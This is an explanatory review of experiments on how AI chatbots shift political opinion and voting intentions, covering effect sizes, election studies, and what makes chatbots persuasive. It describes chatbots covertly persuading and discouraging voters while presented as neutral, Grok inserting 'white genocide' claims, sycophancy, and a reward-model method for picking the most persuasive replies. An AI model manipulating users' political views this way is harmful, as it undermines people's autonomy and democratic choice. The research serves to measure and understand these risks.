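# How AI systems influence public opinion, political discussion and trust in institutions: the evidence

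## What is measured when AI is said to influence opinion

Research on AI and public opinion mainly concerns chatbots and feed algorithms. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program built on a large language model that answers people in written or spoken conversation. A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts that each social media user sees. Many people now learn about politics through these systems. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on both to find out whether they change what people think, how people vote, and how much they trust the press and the government.

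Studies of AI persuasion estimate different quantities, so findings of large and small effects can both be right. In experiments where a chatbot openly tries to persuade people, they often change their minds. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects are much smaller in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an assistant slipped arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, and attitudes moved about a tenth as far as they did after a single openly persuasive chat.

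### How a system can reach an opinion

The most obvious way AI can influence opinion is by arguing. A chatbot can make a case for a policy or a candidate, answer objections and continue for as long as the user does. It might do this because the user asked, because a researcher or company instructed it to, or because of a fault. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

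AI can also influence opinion less noticeably, by selecting what people read. A chatbot that summarizes a tax bill has to leave out most of the bill, and the omissions may affect what the reader thinks of it. A feed algorithm's influence comes almost entirely from selection, since it usually writes nothing itself. It chooses which posts to show and which to put at the top, where people are most likely to read them.

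A chatbot can also agree with or flatter its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that argues for one side would push everyone the same way, shifting the average opinion. One that agrees with everyone would push people further in the direction they already lean, so the two camps could move apart while the average stayed the same. A study that reports only the average would miss this.

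### Outcomes that often run together

"Influence on opinion" covers at least six different outcomes, and a study usually measures one or two of them.

| Outcome | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Policy attitude | Support for or opposition to a policy, often on a five-point scale |
| Vote intention | The candidate or side a person plans to vote for |
| Political action | Turning out to vote, donating, signing a petition |
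| Affective polarization | The gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one |
| Factual belief | Whether a person thinks a checkable statement is true, and how confidently |
| Trust in institutions | Confidence in bodies such as news media, government or the courts |

A change in someone's beliefs often doesn't carry through to their attitudes or their vote. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), in which the political scientist John Zaller looks back on two decades of research, cites work by Gabriel Lenz on people who identify with a party. Lenz found that they readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they choose whom to vote for. Votes also depend on party loyalty, the state of the economy and the candidates themselves, so a changed opinion on one issue, such as college tuition, may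 not be enough to change a vote.

People's beliefs can also change without their attitudes changing. Someone who learns that a statistic about immigration was false may keep the same view of immigration, because that view was never based on the statistic. Similarly, campaigns can raise turnout among their supporters without changing anyone's preferred candidate.

Some differences in reported effects come from how researchers score answers. Many studies turn a five-point scale into a yes or no, counting any degree of support as 1 and everything else as 0. A two-step move from strong opposition to neutrality then leaves a person's score at 0, while a one-step move from neutrality to mild support raises it to 1. The same experiment can therefore show a large effect on one measure and a modest one on the other.

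### Reading an effect size

People who discuss politics with chatbots differ from people who do not in age, education, interest in politics and much else, so simply comparing the two groups would not isolate the chatbot's effect. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots makes the groups alike on average at the start, and any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the chatbot.

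To see how researchers express such a difference, suppose they recruit 2,000 people and randomly give 1,000 of them a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge whenever city traffic comes up. The other 1,000 get the same chatbot without that instruction. A month later, everyone rates the charge from 0 to 100. The first group averages 52 and the second 50. Only 400 people in the first group talked about traffic with the chatbot and so saw its argument, and nobody in the second group saw it.

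- The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to the arguing chatbot, whether or not a person met the argument: 52 − 50 = 2 points.
- The complier effect is the estimated effect on those who met the argument because of their assignment. It divides the 2 points by the share who met it: 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 points.
- The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers are. If it is 25 points here, the intent-to-treat effect is 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 SD and the complier effect 0.2 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.
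- A percentage point is a difference of one on a scale from 0 to 100. If 46 percent of the second group would vote for the charge and 47 percent of the first, the effect on the vote is one percentage point.

A city council worried that a company might switch on such an instruction would want the intent-to-treat effect, while a psychologist studying how good the argument is would want the complier effect. The division used to calculate the complier effect assumes that assignment changed nothing for the 600 people who never talked about traffic. If the instruction also affected the chatbot's answers about parking or buses, the 5-point estimate would be too high or too low.

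In this example, with 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 25, chance alone can easily produce a gap of a point or two. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. Because it includes zero, the result would fall just short of statistical significance. The interval for the complier effect would be wider, from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. Detecting small effects takes thousands of participants. Many studies in this field narrow the interval by asking for people's views beforehand and adjusting for them.

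### What campaigns achieve without chatbots

The size of an effect is hard to judge without a comparison, and political advertising is a good one. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 presidential campaign ads, run from March to November 2016 with 34,000 participants. In each of 29 weeks, a fresh national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people watched campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. They then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

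Small averages might hide large effects that cancel out, so Coppock and colleagues used the series to look for them and found little. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, and attack ads did about as well as promotional ones. They also considered what would have happened if journals had published only the weeks with statistically significant results. Readers would have seen a few striking results, some in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain them. Research on chatbots faces the same risk, because a single surprising experiment can attract a great deal of attention. The *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* correct eight details in the article but don't change its averages or conclusions.

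Participants in those experiments had agreed to watch, unlike voters in a real campaign. The best evidence on real campaigns comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which pooled 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones conducted with a national canvassing organization. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading they think the evidence allows. The result cannot be explained by each side's efforts offsetting the other's, because an opposing campaign does not know which voters the experimenters have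 assigned to which group.

The near-zero figure does not hold for every campaign, which matters for the comparison with AI. When campaigns reached voters more than two months ahead and researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged about 2 points, with a wide interval that just included zero. When they measured it later, it had disappeared. In ballot-measure campaigns, where the options carry no party label, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election voters have already heard both sides, and that party loyalty settles most of what is still undecided.

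Chatbot experiments mostly measure attitudes to policies, so the ballot-measure figure is the fairer of these field benchmarks for them. Comparing a chatbot's effect on a policy attitude with an ad's effect on a presidential vote changes the outcome as well as the persuader, and the change of outcome can make a very large difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment in which online survey takers watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, nearly twenty times the 2016 ads' effect on vote choice. Conversations with four chatbots from mid-2025 raised support by about 20 points on average, roughly one and a half times the video's effect on the same issue and under the same conditions.

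### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message that moves 13 people in 100 in a survey moves far fewer in a campaign. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers an explanation that researchers on AI persuasion still use. To be persuaded, a person must first come across a message and understand it, and then accept it. According to a teaching summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who follow an issue more closely are more likely to receive messages about it, and people resist arguments that clash with their general political outlook only if they know enough to notice the clash. As a result, many of the people who might be easiest to persuade hear hardly any political messages, while those who hear the most tend to be the best equipped to reject them.

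RAS stands for receive, accept and sample, and the last step matters for measurement. In Zaller's account, people usually form an opinion on an issue when asked, from whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds, rather than holding a finished one. Five minutes after a conversation with a chatbot about tuition, the chatbot's arguments are uppermost. A month later, they compete with everything else the person has heard, including arguments from the other side. In his 2012 reassessment, Zaller keeps this core model but concedes that his book overemphasized the opinions it explains best, which are the positions people state in surveys after hearing from political leaders. Other attitudes are harder for anyone to shape.

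For a rough estimate of what a persuasive system does to a whole population, the two steps and the fading can go into one product:

**average change = share of people reached × effect on those reached × part of the effect that lasts**

A typical survey experiment fixes the first factor at one, since everyone in the treatment group has the conversation. If the researchers measure opinion straight afterwards, the experiment also leaves out the third factor. It then measures only the middle factor, which is the number reported in most headlines about AI persuasion.

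Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, collected figures for all three factors. They bought ads on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (0.9 percent) made at least two statements in the conversation. In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for the same tuition policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later, so just under two fifths of the effect lasted. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.04 percentage points, or between four and five people persuaded for every 10,000 who saw the ad.

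The middle factor must be estimated carefully outside the laboratory. A video ad that YouTube viewers cannot skip reaches people easily but gets little of their attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in that setting. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which gives a lasting effect of 0.05 points per viewer, close to the chatbot's figure. The median would have given 0.7 points, about sixteen times the chatbot's figure. They made no such deduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that paid survey takers engaged with it more willingly than people who arrived through the Meta ads. Together, these choices make the comparison about as favorable to the chatbot as it could be.

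Persistence also varies. On the yes-or-no tuition question, less than 40 percent of the effect remained after about a month, compared with about 57 percent on a three-question scale of support for immigrants in the same experiment. If Zaller is right, the three factors are not independent either, because the people a message reaches most easily may be the ones whose opinions it changes least. The product of the factors also describes only a single message from a single sender. Zaller's 1991 article *Information, Values, and Opinion* had already extended the model to citizens who receive two opposing streams of communication, as they usually do in an election.

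Which factor matters most depends on the system. A campaign's chatbot is limited mainly by reach, because the campaign has to find voters and get them to talk with it. A popular assistant already has users, but its reach on a political subject is the share of them whose conversations touch on that subject, and that share can be tiny even when the assistant has hundreds of millions of users.

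## How far a persuasive conversation with a chatbot moves opinion

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran survey experiments during three national elections and a state ballot campaign to measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves voters.

### Three national elections

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans from online survey panels. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in the election and explained why.

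The researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. In fact, they had randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to win support for one of the two candidates, encourage that candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The chatbot had access to the person's voting intention and what they had written, and it could search the internet. After three exchanges, participants answered the same questions again.

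The Canadian and Polish experiments, run before the 2025 elections, followed much the same plan, except that all conversations were about policy. They used several language models and found no detectable difference in how persuasive they were. Some participants talked to chatbots that had to avoid certain kinds of argument, but the table covers only the standard version.

| Election | People who talked with the standard chatbot | Gap in candidate preference, 0–100 scale (95 percent interval) | Gap in vote intention, percentage points |
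|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap compares two groups that heard opposite cases, so it is roughly double the effect of one chatbot. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points toward Carney, and the one for Pierre Poilievre moved them 5.2 points toward Poilievre. In Poland, each side's chatbot moved people about 5.2 points. The gaps are therefore not directly comparable with results from most other experiments, which measure one chatbot against no persuasion at all.

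In all three countries, the chatbots moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters, many of whom had already given the highest possible score. In Canada and Poland, vote intention among people who did not initially support the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 percentage points. The topic also made some difference. In the United States, the gap was about 3.8 points after conversations about policy and about 2 after those about a candidate's character.

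*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One referee pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 on such a scale would be unlikely to change anyone's vote. Lin and colleagues replied by citing their question on vote intention, which forces a choice. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump chatbot.

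The referees also asked why the American effects were so much smaller. The replies give three possible reasons: Americans already knew a lot about Trump, the US race had only two serious candidates, and the American chatbot had the awkward task of winning opponents over while discouraging them from voting. The first reason fits the pattern in ordinary campaigns, where persuasion works least on voters who have already heard both sides. But the experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the three explanations.

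### A ballot measure, with control conversations

The election experiments compared two opposing chatbots, with no neutral conversation as a control. Lin and colleagues included a control in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, run with 501 people in the week before the November 2024 vote. Strong opponents (support below 20 out of 100) talked with either a chatbot arguing for a yes vote or a control chatbot. Strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a chatbot arguing for a no vote or a control chatbot. Everyone in between talked with a chatbot arguing for one side or the other.

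Compared with the control conversation, the chatbot arguing for a yes vote raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and the one arguing for a no vote lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Among people in the middle, support differed by 22.7 points depending on which chatbot they talked to, a far larger gap than in any of the elections. Many voters probably knew little about the measure beforehand and had no party label to guide them, which would make their opinions easier to shift.

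Control conversations are especially useful for people who start near the ends of the scale. Someone who starts at 5 has much more room to drift up than down, so their next answer will tend to be higher even if nobody has argued with them. The control group drifts in the same way, so comparing the two groups removes this drift from the 14.8-point estimate. The estimate is still rough because it is based on only 99 people, and its interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

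### Getting supporters to vote

A chatbot can also help a candidate by making existing supporters more likely to vote. In the US experiment, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris one raised theirs by 2.4. At least half of each group had started at 100 and could not go higher. Talking with their own side's chatbot left the rest 4 to 5 points more likely to vote than talking with the other side's.

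Trying to discourage a candidate's opponents from voting had no detectable effect. Harris supporters were no less likely to say they would vote after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, nor were Trump supporters after talking with the pro-Harris one. Mobilization was also less consistent across countries than persuasion. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became detectably more likely to vote overall, and in Poland only Rafał Trzaskowski's did.

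All of these are stated intentions. Lin and colleagues explained the experiment to participants before the vote to avoid affecting the outcome of the election, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have voted differently.

### What remains after a month

Between 30 and 63 days after the American conversations, 84 percent of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues compared each person's change at the follow-up with their change immediately after the conversation, and estimate that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. On average, someone who had moved 10 points was still 3.4 points from where they began. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, about a quarter of the effect would have remained.

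This method assumes more than a plain comparison of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar, but it does not make people who moved a lot similar to people who moved a little. Some may have changed their answer because the survey made them think about their most important issue, and then kept the new view. Lin and colleagues consider such confounding very unlikely, because only minutes separated the first two measurements. They also support the method with simulations, but these assume that only the conversation changes people's immediate answers, so the simulations cannot reveal this problem.

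In the plain comparison at follow-up, the gap was about a quarter of its original size, roughly three quarters of a point, and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Intention to vote for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points between the groups (interval 0.4 to 5.5), while intention to vote for Trump did not differ at all. The presidential evidence is therefore compatible with a small lasting effect but too imprecise to establish one. Lin and colleagues report no follow-up for the larger Canadian and Polish shifts.

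The evidence that opinion change lasts is clearer for policy issues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three British experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 issues, with a combined sample of 76,977 people. Participants could have more than one persuasive conversation, and the total exceeded 91,000. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

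Among well-known models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or three to four points out of about nine. Similarly, just under two fifths of the effect lasted in the earlier experiment on in-state college tuition.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model. The message moved opinion about two thirds as far as a conversation did. For GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points and the conversation by about 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because reliably detecting a three-point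 difference takes a very large sample.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

The chatbots in the US election experiment appear to have moved opinion of the candidates only slightly more than political ads did, although reports often say they beat ads by a wide margin. Averaged over all participants, the gap between the two chatbots was 2.9 points, or about 1.4 points for each. The 2016 ads changed a candidate's rating by about 1.2 points when converted to a 100-point scale, but this conversion is rough because the ad experiments rated one candidate at a time. Bailey and Torres describe a shift of 3.9 points as roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, but that shift was among likely Trump voters, the group that responded most. The chatbots had a larger advantage on vote intention, which they moved by 1.4 to 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the ads.

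The researchers have described the advantage over political ads in different ways. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. In its replies to the peer reviewers, the team wrote that the effects were not that much larger than those of traditional ads, particularly in the US race.

A fairer test measures chatbots and campaign-style videos in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues did this in their 2026 benchmark, which tested seven of the most capable models then available on 19,145 participants. In their August 2025 experiment on the tuition policy, all four chatbots moved opinion more than the campaign-style video, which moved it 13.5 points.

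Chen and colleagues planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, with chatbots and a video arguing against an increase to 15 dollars an hour. A technical fault left participants looking at a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used the video's effect from their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or about 5.9 after they reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, larger than either estimate, but this comparison is weaker than the one on tuition.

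A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Grok 4 again, along with newer models from the other three companies. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing position. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with each answer scored as support or no support.

| Developer and models | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
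| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive in each column. The order below it is less certain, since the August estimates have standard errors of just over one point, and Grok did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. The best and worst models differed by 4 to 7 points, so the choice of model mattered less than whether people had a persuasive conversation at all.

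Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their evidence is indirect. In their previous study, an older Claude model was about as persuasive as ads, while the 2025 models were more persuasive than ads. The November models did not produce larger effects than the August ones, though the change of design might have hidden an improvement. The November experiment also had no comparison video, and both experiments measured opinion only immediately after the conversation.

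All the November models were more effective when they argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, moved opinion 26.2 points toward that position and 11.8 points away from it. The people who heard the liberal case had opposed the policy beforehand, and they may have held their views less firmly, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models argue better for liberal policies.

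### Chatbots against people

A conversation with a person would be a closer comparison for a chatbot conversation than an ad, because it also allows replies to objections. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which canvassers' conversations with voters had large and lasting effects on prejudice, and an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which AI outperformed human persuaders.

The broadest comparison is a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes. It pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on attitudes or behavior, though AI was less effective at changing people's stated intentions. AI had more effect on behavior than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in two-way exchanges. The experiments cover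 persuasion in general and include forms of AI quite unlike current chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how the best models would compare with a skilled canvasser. They do suggest that people do not resist a message merely because a machine delivers it. Working papers cited in the replies to the referees support this, finding that describing the same persuader as a human or as an AI made no significant difference to how far beliefs changed.

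### The cost of a persuaded voter

The earlier framework paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that campaigns would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter using chatbots, compared with about $100 using conventional methods. These estimates come from a simulation that included the cost of getting people's attention. More persuasive models could lower the chatbot figure if their larger effects last as long and voters are as willing to talk with them.

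The main limit is scale. In that study's trial on Meta's platforms, so few people who saw the ad went on to a real conversation that lastingly persuading 10,000 people would require showing it to 20 to 25 million. A campaign would also reach the most willing people first, so the cost of each additional voter would probably rise. Television and online video don't have this limit, so the framework paper judged conventional persuasion much easier to expand.

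### Paid attention, awareness and the wish to please

People on survey panels expect to complete a task, and those who choose a study involving AI may be unusually open to it. A referee raised this concern about the US experiment, and Lin and colleagues agreed that their participants might respond more than other people would. In an exploratory analysis, they found larger effects among people who trusted AI more and smaller ones among people more involved in politics, though the effects remained significant in the less trusting and more involved groups. About 6 percent of the Americans who completed the opening questions dropped out before the end. The rates were similar for both chatbots, so dropout is unlikely to have biased the comparison between them, but the experiment did not test how people who would never have signed up would react.

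In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still receive the full fee, yet conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Payment alone therefore does not explain how much people engaged. Many seem to have found the discussion interesting once it was under way, but outside an experiment the difficulty is getting people to start a conversation.

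Accounts differ on whether participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), they did, but the supplement to the article describes the instructions quoted above, which called the AI neutral. Participants could presumably tell within a message or two which candidate it favored, but they may have been less guarded than voters would be with a chatbot that carried a campaign's name. The experiments may therefore overstate how persuasive an openly partisan chatbot would be. They are closer to the case of an assistant that users believe is impartial.

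Participants might also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted and given it. Random assignment and a control group do not rule this out, because people who want to please would agree with whichever chatbot they got, and the control group receives no hint about the desired answer. Follow-up surveys help somewhat, because a hint should be weaker after a month, and more than a third of the effect in the first British experiment remained by then.

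Better evidence on whether participants were just being polite comes from comparing chatbots that argued for the same candidate in different ways. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Those chatbots still praised their candidate and asked for support, so participants could have guessed the desired answer about as easily. Even if politeness explained all of the remaining gap, more than half of the original gap in Canada and over three quarters of it in Poland would need another explanation.

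## What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots in Canada and Poland became far less persuasive when they had to avoid facts, so the content of a conversation matters. Hackenburg and colleagues designed their three British experiments to find out what else matters. They randomly assigned participants to chatbots that differed in size, post-training (the training that follows a language model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves), instructions, and the information they had about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added to the average shift in opinion on the 100-point agreement scale.

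| Change | Shift without the change | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Selecting an open model's most persuasive replies | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting a commercial model's most persuasive replies | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
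| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Model size

The largest model in the experiments, Grok 3, probably took about 60,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The effect of size is hard to isolate because each company does its own post-training and keeps the details secret. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore trained a set of open models, which anyone can modify, on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points of persuasion (interval 1.4 to 2.3).

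Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger. It also moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the researchers' trend line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. They conclude that post-training matters more than size among the most advanced models. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and that the trend continues beyond the models tested.

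### Selecting persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their first method was to train open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the models would imitate them. This added almost nothing. The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with each person's opinion before and after.
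2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on this material to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. This copy was the reward model.
3. Each time a new participant wrote something, the persuading chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. The same thing happened at every turn, with scores that took account of the whole conversation so far.

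The reward model made the chatbot more persuasive only by picking the best of several replies it might have given anyway, without training the chatbot itself. Across the two open models, the gain was about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That gain of roughly half is presumably the source of the claim in the paper's abstract that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent.

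Commercial models gained much less, about 6 percent on average, and showed no detectable gain in the second experiment. Their drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The method therefore matters most for small models. Someone who cannot use a leading company's model for propaganda could get similar results from a free one, although they would first need a large collection of conversations with measurements of how much each one changed a person's opinion.

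### Instructions

In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, show that similar people already agreed, appeal to the person's moral values, or use techniques from parliamentary debates. One was based on deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out a person's views and listens before making an argument. Another described all the strategies and let the model choose.

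Chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to present plenty of facts and evidence. With that instruction they moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction, a gain of 27 percent. The next best instruction added 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction, but they may still work well for human campaigners, since people may find a chatbot's empathy less convincing.

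Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. The table shows each model's effect in percentage points, averaged over the tuition and minimum wage questions.

| Model | Simple instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
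| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to their margins of error. The losses for the two GPT models are the clearest result, so the best instruction for one model can be a poor one for another.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling their representative, and people's opinions shifted more in conversations with more of these appeals. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the person has started to agree, in which case the appeal would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

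### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think their most effective methods worked largely by increasing information density, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. To measure it, they had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in 668,823 chatbot messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87, where the maximum is 1).

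Chatbots were more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more claims. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because only eight instructions were compared. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. In a broader analysis of every combination of model, training, instruction and personalization, information density accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasion, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

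This does not prove that the facts caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or better organized. The number of claims also doesn't explain every result. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by banning the chatbot from using them, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a chatbot worse in other ways too.

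*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of limiting how much a chatbot could say. The study compared AI models with 56 elite debaters in text conversations about British policy. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the chatbots produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the chatbots.

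That advantage disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot write about 55 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less from it. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

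The chatbot's advantage therefore came from its speed and volume, but the experiment reduced length, speed and number of claims together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In an analysis that included both the number of words and the number of claims, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims from roughly three per conversation to between four and five without a detectable gain in persuasion. With that few claims, they were as persuasive as the restricted chatbot was with 12.

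More claims might persuade people because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or because people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Long, rapid replies might also leave people little time to think of objections, but opinions formed that way would normally fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. In a follow-up five to ten months later, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained (1.9 of 12.9 points), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

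People also vary widely around the average. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants restated their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their view, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Logical appeals had no clear association with persuasion, and appeals to authority were associated with less of it, both among the 32 people in this analysis and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment.

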